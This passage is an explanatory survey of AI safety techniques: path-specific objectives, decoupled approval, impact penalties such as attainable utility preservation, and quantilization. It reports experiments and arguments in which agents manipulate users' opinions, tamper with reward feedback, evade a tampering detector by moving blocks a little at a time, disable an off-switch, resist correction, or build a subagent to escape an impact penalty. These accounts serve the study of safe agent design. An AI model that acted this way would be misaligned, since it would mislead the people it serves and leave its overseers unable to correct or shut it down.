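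The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. Holtman gave a numerical example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a critique of the proposed remedy. A system suggests up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click each cat post half the time. They click a first panda post only 40% of the time, but if they do, they develop a taste for pandas and click all the rest. Five cat posts earn 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts earn 2, so a system that maximizes clicks shows pandas.

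The remedy is to reward the system for the clicks it would have received if the user's opinions had stayed as they were. The panda posts are then worth only about 0.66 clicks, so the system shows cats. To estimate these hypothetical clicks, Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

Removing the path doesn't stop the system from changing opinions as a side effect. If every available post is inflammatory, opinions will change whichever one the system chooses. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between intended effects and side effects with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if the money had been coming anyway. He didn't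 intend to destroy the car, even if he knew he would. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same graphical test as the control incentive.

### Delicate and stable parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers would struggle to write a suitable reward for it, and manipulable if deliberately acting on it could easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical even to write down which beliefs a recommender should encourage. Subtlety can have other causes. The law may forbid a trading system from deliberately moving a price. Designers could easily write a penalty for tampering with a reward function, but the function might no longer apply it once tampered with.

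Removing the agent's incentive to control a delicate part of the world makes people safer only if that part is also stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but would stay shut even if used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people meet influences from many directions and can think for themselves. A designer would find this guess very hard to prove, though one bad example could refute it. Impact penalties such as attainable utility preservation don't require the part to be stable, because they discourage the change itself, whatever the agent's reason for it.

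### Calculating the objective

Divide the state of the world into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$, which is everything else. An ordinary agent values an action $a$ at $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$, where $Z_a$ is the course the delicate part takes after $a$. The path-specific objective replaces this with

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action. To calculate it, the designer first forecasts how the delicate part would develop after the default action. For each action the agent is considering, the designer then works out the return as if the delicate part followed that forecast and everything else followed from the action. (The formal definition also subtracts the return from the default action, but this is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect which is best.) In the diagram, this cuts every path from the decision to $Z$, so the theorem rules out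 a control incentive over it.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
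| Barge | The person falls into the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Under that assumption, pushing gains nothing and the short way stays blocked, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The designers intend this lower return because the reward function leaves out something they care about.

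In this example, adding a penalty for barging would also have worked. With a penalty of 11, the standard agent's behaviour would score −1 and the path-specific agent's would still score 1. But path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

The agent does respond if the delicate part changes for some other reason. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way, since the person was already in the river. Its average return rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging included.

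### Choosing the default

A designer can forecast the delicate part in three ways. Farquhar and colleagues tried all of them in a simulated recommendation service.

| Forecast | What the designer needs | Version in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline: what would happen under a trusted policy | A simulator good enough to replay the whole system | A recommender that picks articles at random |
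| State baseline: a rule for how the delicate part usually changes | Knowledge of its natural course | Each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with them at each step |
| Fixed state: no change at all | A record of its current or initial state, and a reason to expect little change | Preferences stay at their starting values |

The policy baseline is the most principled, and the other two are approximations. In all three cases, the forecast must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive would return.

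But the forecast should account for what has already happened. A commenter on Taylor's post imagined an agent that sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. If the coin landed heads, somebody will press a button that makes only paperclips valuable; if it landed tails, only staples will be valuable. Under Taylor's rule, the agent ignores the coin and always makes whichever product has the higher price. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline starts from the state at the moment of decision, so an agent using it would take the coin into account.

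Their simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of small neural networks recommended articles and earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often. Users also grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Every so often, the training program copied the most successful networks over the least successful ones. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by recommending well. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that decided which networks were copied.

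Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three forecasts slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and the extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

But the simulated users' preferences still drifted, even though the objective removed the reward for changing them. The preferences were unstable, so a completely random recommender also changed them somewhat. They moved faster when users kept seeing the same topic, which happens when a recommender predicts their interests well.

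### Protecting the reward itself

Several earlier proposals are special cases of the method in which the delicate part is the reward function or the feedback behind it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares some of them in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent gets a corrected function if it passes the user. It can also change the function by stepping on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

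Current-reward-function optimization, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is a fixed-state forecast. At step $k$ the agent judges the future by the reward function it has now, $\Theta_k$, and not by the one it will have later. It therefore maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. This removes the gain from switching the tiles, but whether the agent accepts correction depends on how it expects to act later:

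- If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it protects the old one. It avoids the user as well as the tiles, and gathers rocks.
- If it plans as though the current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. It gets corrected on the way and gathers diamonds.

So freezing the reward function can make an agent resist correction, which corrigibility is meant to prevent. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce the second kind of agent, which is consistent with Orseau and Armstrong's result on interruptions. Their guarantee also assumes that the reward function cannot directly affect the rest of the world. That would be false if, for instance, an agent could change its reward function to convince others that it would cooperate.

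An agent with a counterfactual reward function maximizes the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a safe baseline policy, such as going to the user and staying there. In the grid world, it infers that the user would have asked for diamonds. Unlike the agent that ignores future changes, it can prepare for a correction before one arrives. It may also have an incentive to learn more about what the user would have chosen, and it could do so in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user by force.

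Decoupled approval, described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), changes the training procedure and needs no causal model of the environment. It draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent performs one, and a supervisor scores the other, called the query. Training then makes only the query more or less likely, depending on its score. If the performed action tampers with the feedback, it inflates the score of an unrelated query, so training doesn't reward the tampering.

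The mathematics is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds to the score. The training update is proportional to $(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, where the gradient is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Since $c$ comes from the performed action, it is independent of $k$, and its average contribution is

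$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] = 0$$

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so they cannot all rise together. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the query is, so it wouldn't cover an agent that persuaded its supervisor to prefer one particular action.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agents can move the blocks.

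| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a trained tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the detector learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of the agent that had nothing to gain from it. Much of the improvement over standard training came from approval alone, because these agents seek immediate approval and gain nothing from setting up later chances to tamper. (MONA, a later method, also trains agents to seek immediate approval.) However, the supervisor was close to ideal, because it was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor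 would have to judge the long-term consequences of each action unaided.

### Worlds that never happen

Armstrong and Gorman object that the agent may have no data about the hypothetical world in the calculation. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and wants to sell expensive weapons. A new player who loses to somebody with a flashy mace comes to overrate maces, but also learns how to fight with one. The designers treat the player's opinion of the weapons as protected, so the system must predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace without coming to overrate it.

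No such player appears in the data, so a model that attributes mace sales to players' opinions and one that attributes them to players' skills both fit the data perfectly. The correction works only with the first model, because with the second, holding opinions fixed changes nothing and the system keeps pushing the mace. A few unusual players, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, may fill the gap in the data, but the system would then treat everybody like that artist.

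The researchers who proposed the control incentive agreed in the comments that removing it doesn't protect a variable from side effects, so they added "instrumental" to its name. Armstrong replied that the danger went beyond side effects, because a system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the protected variable on purpose. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for recommenders, because changes in a user's opinions probably correlate with almost everything else about the user.

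More varied data could help with the mace. Over several time steps, even unlimited experiments may not be enough, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user more loyal. The loyal user visits more often and clicks more, and those clicks should count. The extra visits also change the user's tastes, which leads to further clicks that should not count. To separate the two effects, the designer needs to know how often a user would click if they visited like a loyal user but their tastes developed like those of a less loyal one. No experiment can measure this directly, because the same user would have to be both loyal and not loyal.

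With a simulator, the designer can run the world once with the default action and once with the candidate action, using the same random numbers, and then combine the delicate part from the first run with everything else from the second. Without one, the designer has to make causal assumptions that experiments cannot check. A poor forecast of the delicate part still formally removes the agent's incentive to influence it, provided the forecast doesn't depend on the action, but the agent may then be optimizing for a world quite unlike the real one. The designer must also decide what belongs to the delicate part and measure it, which is hard when it consists of somebody's beliefs.

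### The designer's model and the agent's

An explicit agent could apply a path-specific objective each time it acts, by editing its own world model. The designer can also apply the objective during training, and then only the designer needs a model. The recommenders in the simulation were networks with a single layer of 100 units. The researchers didn't have to find a causal model inside them, because they calculated the hypothetical clicks themselves and changed the score.

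*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes the same choice. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, designers need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or knowledge of how the users' preferences would develop naturally. Carey thinks this helps explain why the method has had few practical uses. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive. Even an agent that could predict the effect of every action might be unable to answer questions about worlds that cannot happen.

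As with utility indifference, the guarantee is weaker when designers apply the objective only in training. The learning method also affects how often agents tamper. When Uesato and colleagues removed a statistical correction from the Q-learning version of decoupled approval, tampering rose from 12% to 19% of episodes, although the feedback was the same.

Ward and colleagues point out that a causal diagram can represent either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be. They show that the two diagrams imply the same intentions if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it still acts as well as possible when its circumstances change. Otherwise they can differ. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. A diagram of the real world shows that Louis got what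 he wanted by hitting the pedestrian, but he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle and didn't intend to hit him. Similarly, a designer's diagram can show that a recommender gains nothing by changing opinions, even though the trained network has learned to favour the posts that change them.

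## Impact penalties based on what the agent could still achieve

A path-specific objective protects the parts of the world that a designer has singled out, but many accidents involve things nobody thought to include. A designer can easily reward a factory robot for assembling widgets, but can't list everything it shouldn't do along the way, such as spilling paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring a worker. Researchers call this kind of damage a side effect. With an impact penalty, designers try to discourage all side effects at once by reducing the agent's reward for any large change it makes to the world.

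This matters for corrigibility because correction takes time. Designers can fix a reward function once they spot a mistake in it, but by then the robot may already have wrecked an expensive machine. Turner and colleagues therefore treat design as a repeated game, in which the designers supply a reward function, see what the agent does, and supply a better one. In the meantime, the agent should keep its ability to pursue whatever goal they eventually settle on.

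### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on all irreversible changes. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, because the detour reduces its reward very little. An agent making an omelette should still break the eggs, which a ban would forbid, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

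A simple choice for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can never get back, so breaking another ninety-nine costs nothing extra. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of its own reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$ and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room contains two vases, so there are four possible states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, the penalty is 3/4.

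The exact calculation covers every pair of states, which makes it impractical for anything larger than a gridworld, a small world made of squares.

### The attainable utility penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the question of which states the agent can still reach with the question of how well it could still pursue various goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, and the agent learns the action values $Q_i$ for each one. The penalty for an action $a$ is the total amount by which it changes those values compared with the baseline action $\varnothing$, which is doing nothing:

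$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The agent then maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

The usual scale is $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now. Dividing the penalty by this scale keeps it from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues suggest interpreting $\lambda$ as the designer's estimate of how wrong the main reward function might be. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state.

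Suppose the coffee robot has two auxiliary goals, arranging flowers and watching the window. It can cut across the room and smash a vase, or go round.

| Action | Task reward | Flowers $Q_1$ | Window $Q_2$ | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | Total with $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut across | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Go round | 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

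The robot goes around the vase. If $\lambda$ were below 0.2, it would smash the vase, and if $\lambda$ were above 9, it would stay where it is.

One of these goals happens to involve a vase, but the penalty can work without such a goal. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the auxiliary goals contained no information about what people care about. Five such goals were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. For example, a crate wedged in a corner makes almost any goal that involves the crate harder to achieve.

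### What to compare the world with

Much of the research on impact penalties concerns the baseline, because a poor choice gives the agent new reasons to misbehave.

One obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but the penalty then also counts changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touched the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and AUP led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Researchers call this behavior interference.

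The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. It removes the agent's reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But it can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes what it was rewarded for. For example, an agent might earn a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

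AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares taking an action in the current state with doing nothing in that state. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. AUP penalizes each effect only once and never penalizes inaction.

The stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it falls, the fall has become part of what would happen if the agent did nothing. To catch such effects, the agent can use a rollout, simulating several steps of inaction after each option with a model of the world and comparing the results.

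AUP also penalizes increases in the agent's abilities. Suppose the agent expects to be shut down if it does nothing. After a shutdown, it could achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so escaping would greatly increase its auxiliary action values. A penalty on decreases alone would leave it free to escape. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects, which seems to give up this protection.

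### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds by changing one at a time:

- Options: reach the goal without pushing a crate into a corner for good.
- Damage: reach the goal without bumping into a person who is pacing up and down.
- Correction: leave the off-switch alone, even though this means a shutdown before the agent can reach the goal.
- Offset: rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and don't put it back.
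- Interference: reach the goal without blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

The reward function included only the goal or the rescue. The main experiments used 30 random auxiliary goals and a $\lambda$ of 0.67. Apart from the standard agent and the model-free version of AUP, every agent had a perfect model of its gridworld and planned nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
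|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a world model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard agent, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

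The standard agent passes Offset and Interference because it has no penalty to reduce. The tested version of relative reachability does worse than full AUP, but it used the inaction baseline and penalized only decreases. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on changes in both directions. So the table is better evidence for those two design choices than for AUP's use of general goals.

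### Why AUP without a world model disables the off-switch

In the Correction environment, a shutdown ends the episode unless the agent disables the off-switch within its first two steps. The full AUP agent allows the shutdown, but the model-free version, which learns its action values by trial and error and runs no simulations, disables the switch.

This happens because $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing goal $i$ as well as possible. For most goals, the best action after waiting is to disable the off-switch. So the agent compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, and the two values are almost the same.

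Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount factor from their experiments, 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. They put the value of waiting one step at 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with an actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 250.

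A rollout corrects this by making the agent wait in both branches. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a later account of the experiments, describes comparing disabling the switch and then waiting four steps with waiting all five steps. The agent is still running at the end of the first branch and off at the end of the second, so the penalty is large. But the agent can only make this comparison if it has a model that predicts the shutdown.

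Raising $\lambda$ is a poor substitute for the model. Model-free AUP left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, but at those settings the agent never reached the goal in any of the gridworlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which sets every auxiliary action value to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives $1-\lambda$ for finishing its task, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1.

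Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar off-switch test. With the inaction baseline, they too found that an agent penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while an agent penalized for all changes didn't. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they found that the starting-state baseline also protected the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Their results didn't carry over to another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, so the protection depends partly on how the designer represents a shutdown.

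AUP also differs from utility indifference in that it leaves the agent with a reason to stay on but penalizes acting on that reason. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced AUP, proves that an agent will accept shutdown if the penalty for avoiding it exceeds the extra utility it could gain by staying on. A large enough gain could still make resistance worthwhile. The penalty can also discourage an agent from switching itself off when nobody was going to shut it down, since that changes its abilities just as much. But AUP doesn't cover everything that corrigibility requires. According to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, AUP agents will generally accept shutdown but may still manipulate people, as long as they don't gain power by doing so.

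### SafeLife

Learning 30 sets of action values is very easy in a gridworld with a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it. It earns rewards for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red ones. It should leave green patterns alone, but its reward doesn't depend on them.

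A random reward for each state would have been hopeless here, because the agent could never have learned the action values. Turner and colleagues built a single auxiliary goal in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. They used these recordings to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture and then tries to reconstruct it. This one had to compress each picture into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose what the number stood for.
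3. Another network spent a million steps learning the action values for this reward.

They then froze the action-value network and trained the agent for another 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. They raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during this training, because the agent would have learned to do nothing if the penalty had been too large early on.

The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm (PPO) trained without a penalty.

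| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty should make reward harder to earn. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. They also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. This prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

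These results are encouraging but not very stable. In separate runs on easy building levels, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary goals unexpectedly made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The main comparison also tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. In another experiment, however, every episode used a new level, and AUP still caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty.

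By this point, networks had learned the auxiliary reward, its action values and the agent's policy. Three things remained explicit: the action that counted as doing nothing, the formula that subtracted one action value from another, and the schedule for $\lambda$. The penalty was used only in the training reward, so the trained agent acted without calculating it. Turner later rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps much of the formula but applies it to other models' scores.

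The SafeLife agent had no world model and ran no rollouts, so it used the one-step comparison that had failed the off-switch test. The experiment showed that a largely learned version of AUP can reduce damage to an agent's surroundings. It didn't test whether such an agent would let anybody turn it off, because none of the four SafeLife tasks had an off-switch.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

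Every version of the stepwise baseline needs a safe way of doing nothing. A cleaning robot can safely stop, but a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. An agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Attainable Utility Preservation* replies that the stepwise comparison is sound and the agent just needs a more suitable policy for its rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default, which seems right for a car. For a general-purpose agent, somebody would have to work out a safe default for each kind of task, and part of the appeal of an impact penalty was that nobody would need to know the task in detail.

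The stepwise baseline removes good reasons for offsetting as well as bad ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel the penalty. One proposal is to return to the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for having completed its task, so that it has no incentive to undo the result. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the agent then has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, so that it can keep collecting the reward. They suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the side effects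 of carrying it out, which it should undo. This would need much the same causal knowledge as a path-specific objective.

### Penalties on harmless and useful changes

An impact penalty measures the size of a change, and large changes can be good. If an agent found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its job, the penalty would discourage the agent from using it. Lindner and colleagues also describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No value of $\lambda$ solves this, because a value high enough to prevent the toxic waste would also shut down the plant.

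AUP is more flexible than a penalty on mass, because the designer can choose auxiliary goals that the toxic waste would harm and the oxygen wouldn't. But choosing them brings back the original problem of listing what matters. The other reply is to accept the loss and use AUP agents only for limited jobs. Designers would start with very little permitted impact and allow more until the agent becomes useful. This worked in the gridworlds, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of $\lambda$ may be so narrow that lowering $\lambda$ by one step takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

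Another concern is that in chaotic environments, where any action changes almost everything, the penalty might stop the agent from moving at all. Results from SafeLife partly ease this concern, since the environment is fairly chaotic and the agents still did their tasks. But they stopped moving when the final $\lambda$ was well above 0.5.

### Whose abilities the penalty measures

AUP measures the agent's own abilities as a proxy for everyone else's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points this out when it contrasts AUP with a rule that protects the people an agent might harm. The proxy works well when the agent moves among the things it might break. A 2021 note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* concedes that effects on the other side of the world may never affect the agent's action values, and predicts problems for agents that don't physically interact with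 their surroundings.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* raises a serious objection. An agent could build a second machine that keeps the agent's own ability to achieve each auxiliary goal at the level it would have been anyway. The agent then does nothing, which is never penalized, while the machine does the work without any penalty. The post describes this as one case of a general weakness: because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions.

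The second machine remains under some constraints with the inaction baseline but can have none with the stepwise baseline. Designers who choose the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting therefore widen this loophole. The objection is also more serious for AUP than for relative reachability. Relative reachability is meant to keep the agent able to reach many states, and under the inaction baseline a second machine doesn't let the agent escape that requirement. AUP is also meant to stop the agent from becoming too powerful, and a second machine mostly removes that protection.

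*Towards a New Impact Measure* argued that building a powerful successor is about as impactful as being one. The examples in the later post seem to refute this, at least for the formula as written, because the successor's power doesn't count unless the agent can use it. A better defence is that the agent would find it hard to keep its ability to achieve many auxiliary goals constant all at once. The post says this makes the trick harder but expects a capable agent to manage it. One commenter considered dropping the comparison with inaction and penalizing any rise in how well the auxiliary goals could be achieved. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting better at those goals, because the penalty would apply whether the rise came from a person or from a machine the agent had built.

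### Impact in many small steps

An agent might also try to divide one drastic act into many steps that each look harmless. *Towards a New Impact Measure* addresses this with the triangle inequality, by which the sizes of the separate changes add up to at least the size of the overall change. Suppose an agent takes over a warehouse and its ability to achieve some goal rises from 10 to 60. The total penalty is 50 whether the rise happens in one step or in fifty steps of 1, and it is higher if the ability goes up and down along the way.

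The argument only works if the unit used to measure impact doesn't grow as the agent's abilities grow. The post uses the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and keeps the smallest value calculated so far. Dividing by the agent's current total ability, as in the gridworld experiments, is less safe because the agent can reduce its total penalty by gaining ability in small steps. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for going from 10 to 60 in one jump would be 50/10 = 5, while the total for fifty equal steps would be 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/59, or about 1.8.

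Delay is harder to deal with than division. The post acknowledges that an agent could delay its impact until after the period that the penalty covers. It proposes penalizing any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its main goal than doing nothing would, reasoning that an agent honestly pursuing that goal wouldn't need such actions. The post calls this idea promising but doesn't prove that it works.

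Judging each step separately can also make harmless plans look dangerous. In a rollout, the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent considering a jump must therefore assume it will do nothing about the landing.

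## Quantilization: sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

Unlike path-specific objectives and impact penalties, quantilization doesn't require anyone to decide, even roughly, what counts as damage. It starts from a way of acting that people already consider safe enough, such as what a careful person would do, and limits how far the agent can depart from it. If the agent is at most ten times as likely as the careful person to take any given action, it does at most ten times as much harm on average, whatever the harm turns out to be.

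Jessica Taylor presented quantilization at a workshop in 2016. MIRI summarizes the motivating example as an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution $D$, which gives each action a probability, a utility function $U$ and a fraction $q$. It then does three things:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
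2. It goes down the ranking until the base probabilities of the actions add up to $q$.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

An action in the top fraction therefore gets probability $D(a)/q$, except that the last one may only partly fit. Suppose careful traders choose among four strategies:

| Strategy | Careful traders | Expected profit | Maximizer | Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ |
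|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a rumour to move the price | 1% | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| Research individual companies | 14% | 8 | 0% | 90% |
| Buy an index fund | 55% | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Hold cash | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The rumour takes up 1 percentage point of the top 10, and company research fills the other 9. With $q=1$ the agent just imitates the traders. As $q$ approaches 0, it turns into a maximizer restricted to things that traders sometimes do. (If several actions tie at the cut-off, Taylor's definition orders them arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a version that shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to $D$.)

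### Why harm grows at most 1/q times

Let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which is never negative. No action gets more than $1/q$ times its base probability, so

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

where $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$. The proof works for any $c$, so nobody has to write it down. If a careful person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.001$ causes it at most one time in a thousand. That is the worst case, in which every disastrous action ranks in the top 0.1%. If disastrous actions are no more common near the top of the ranking than elsewhere, the quantilizer causes no more disasters than the person does.

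*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely fine even if nobody has checked it, but someone who searches hard for the best one might end up choosing only among bad ones.

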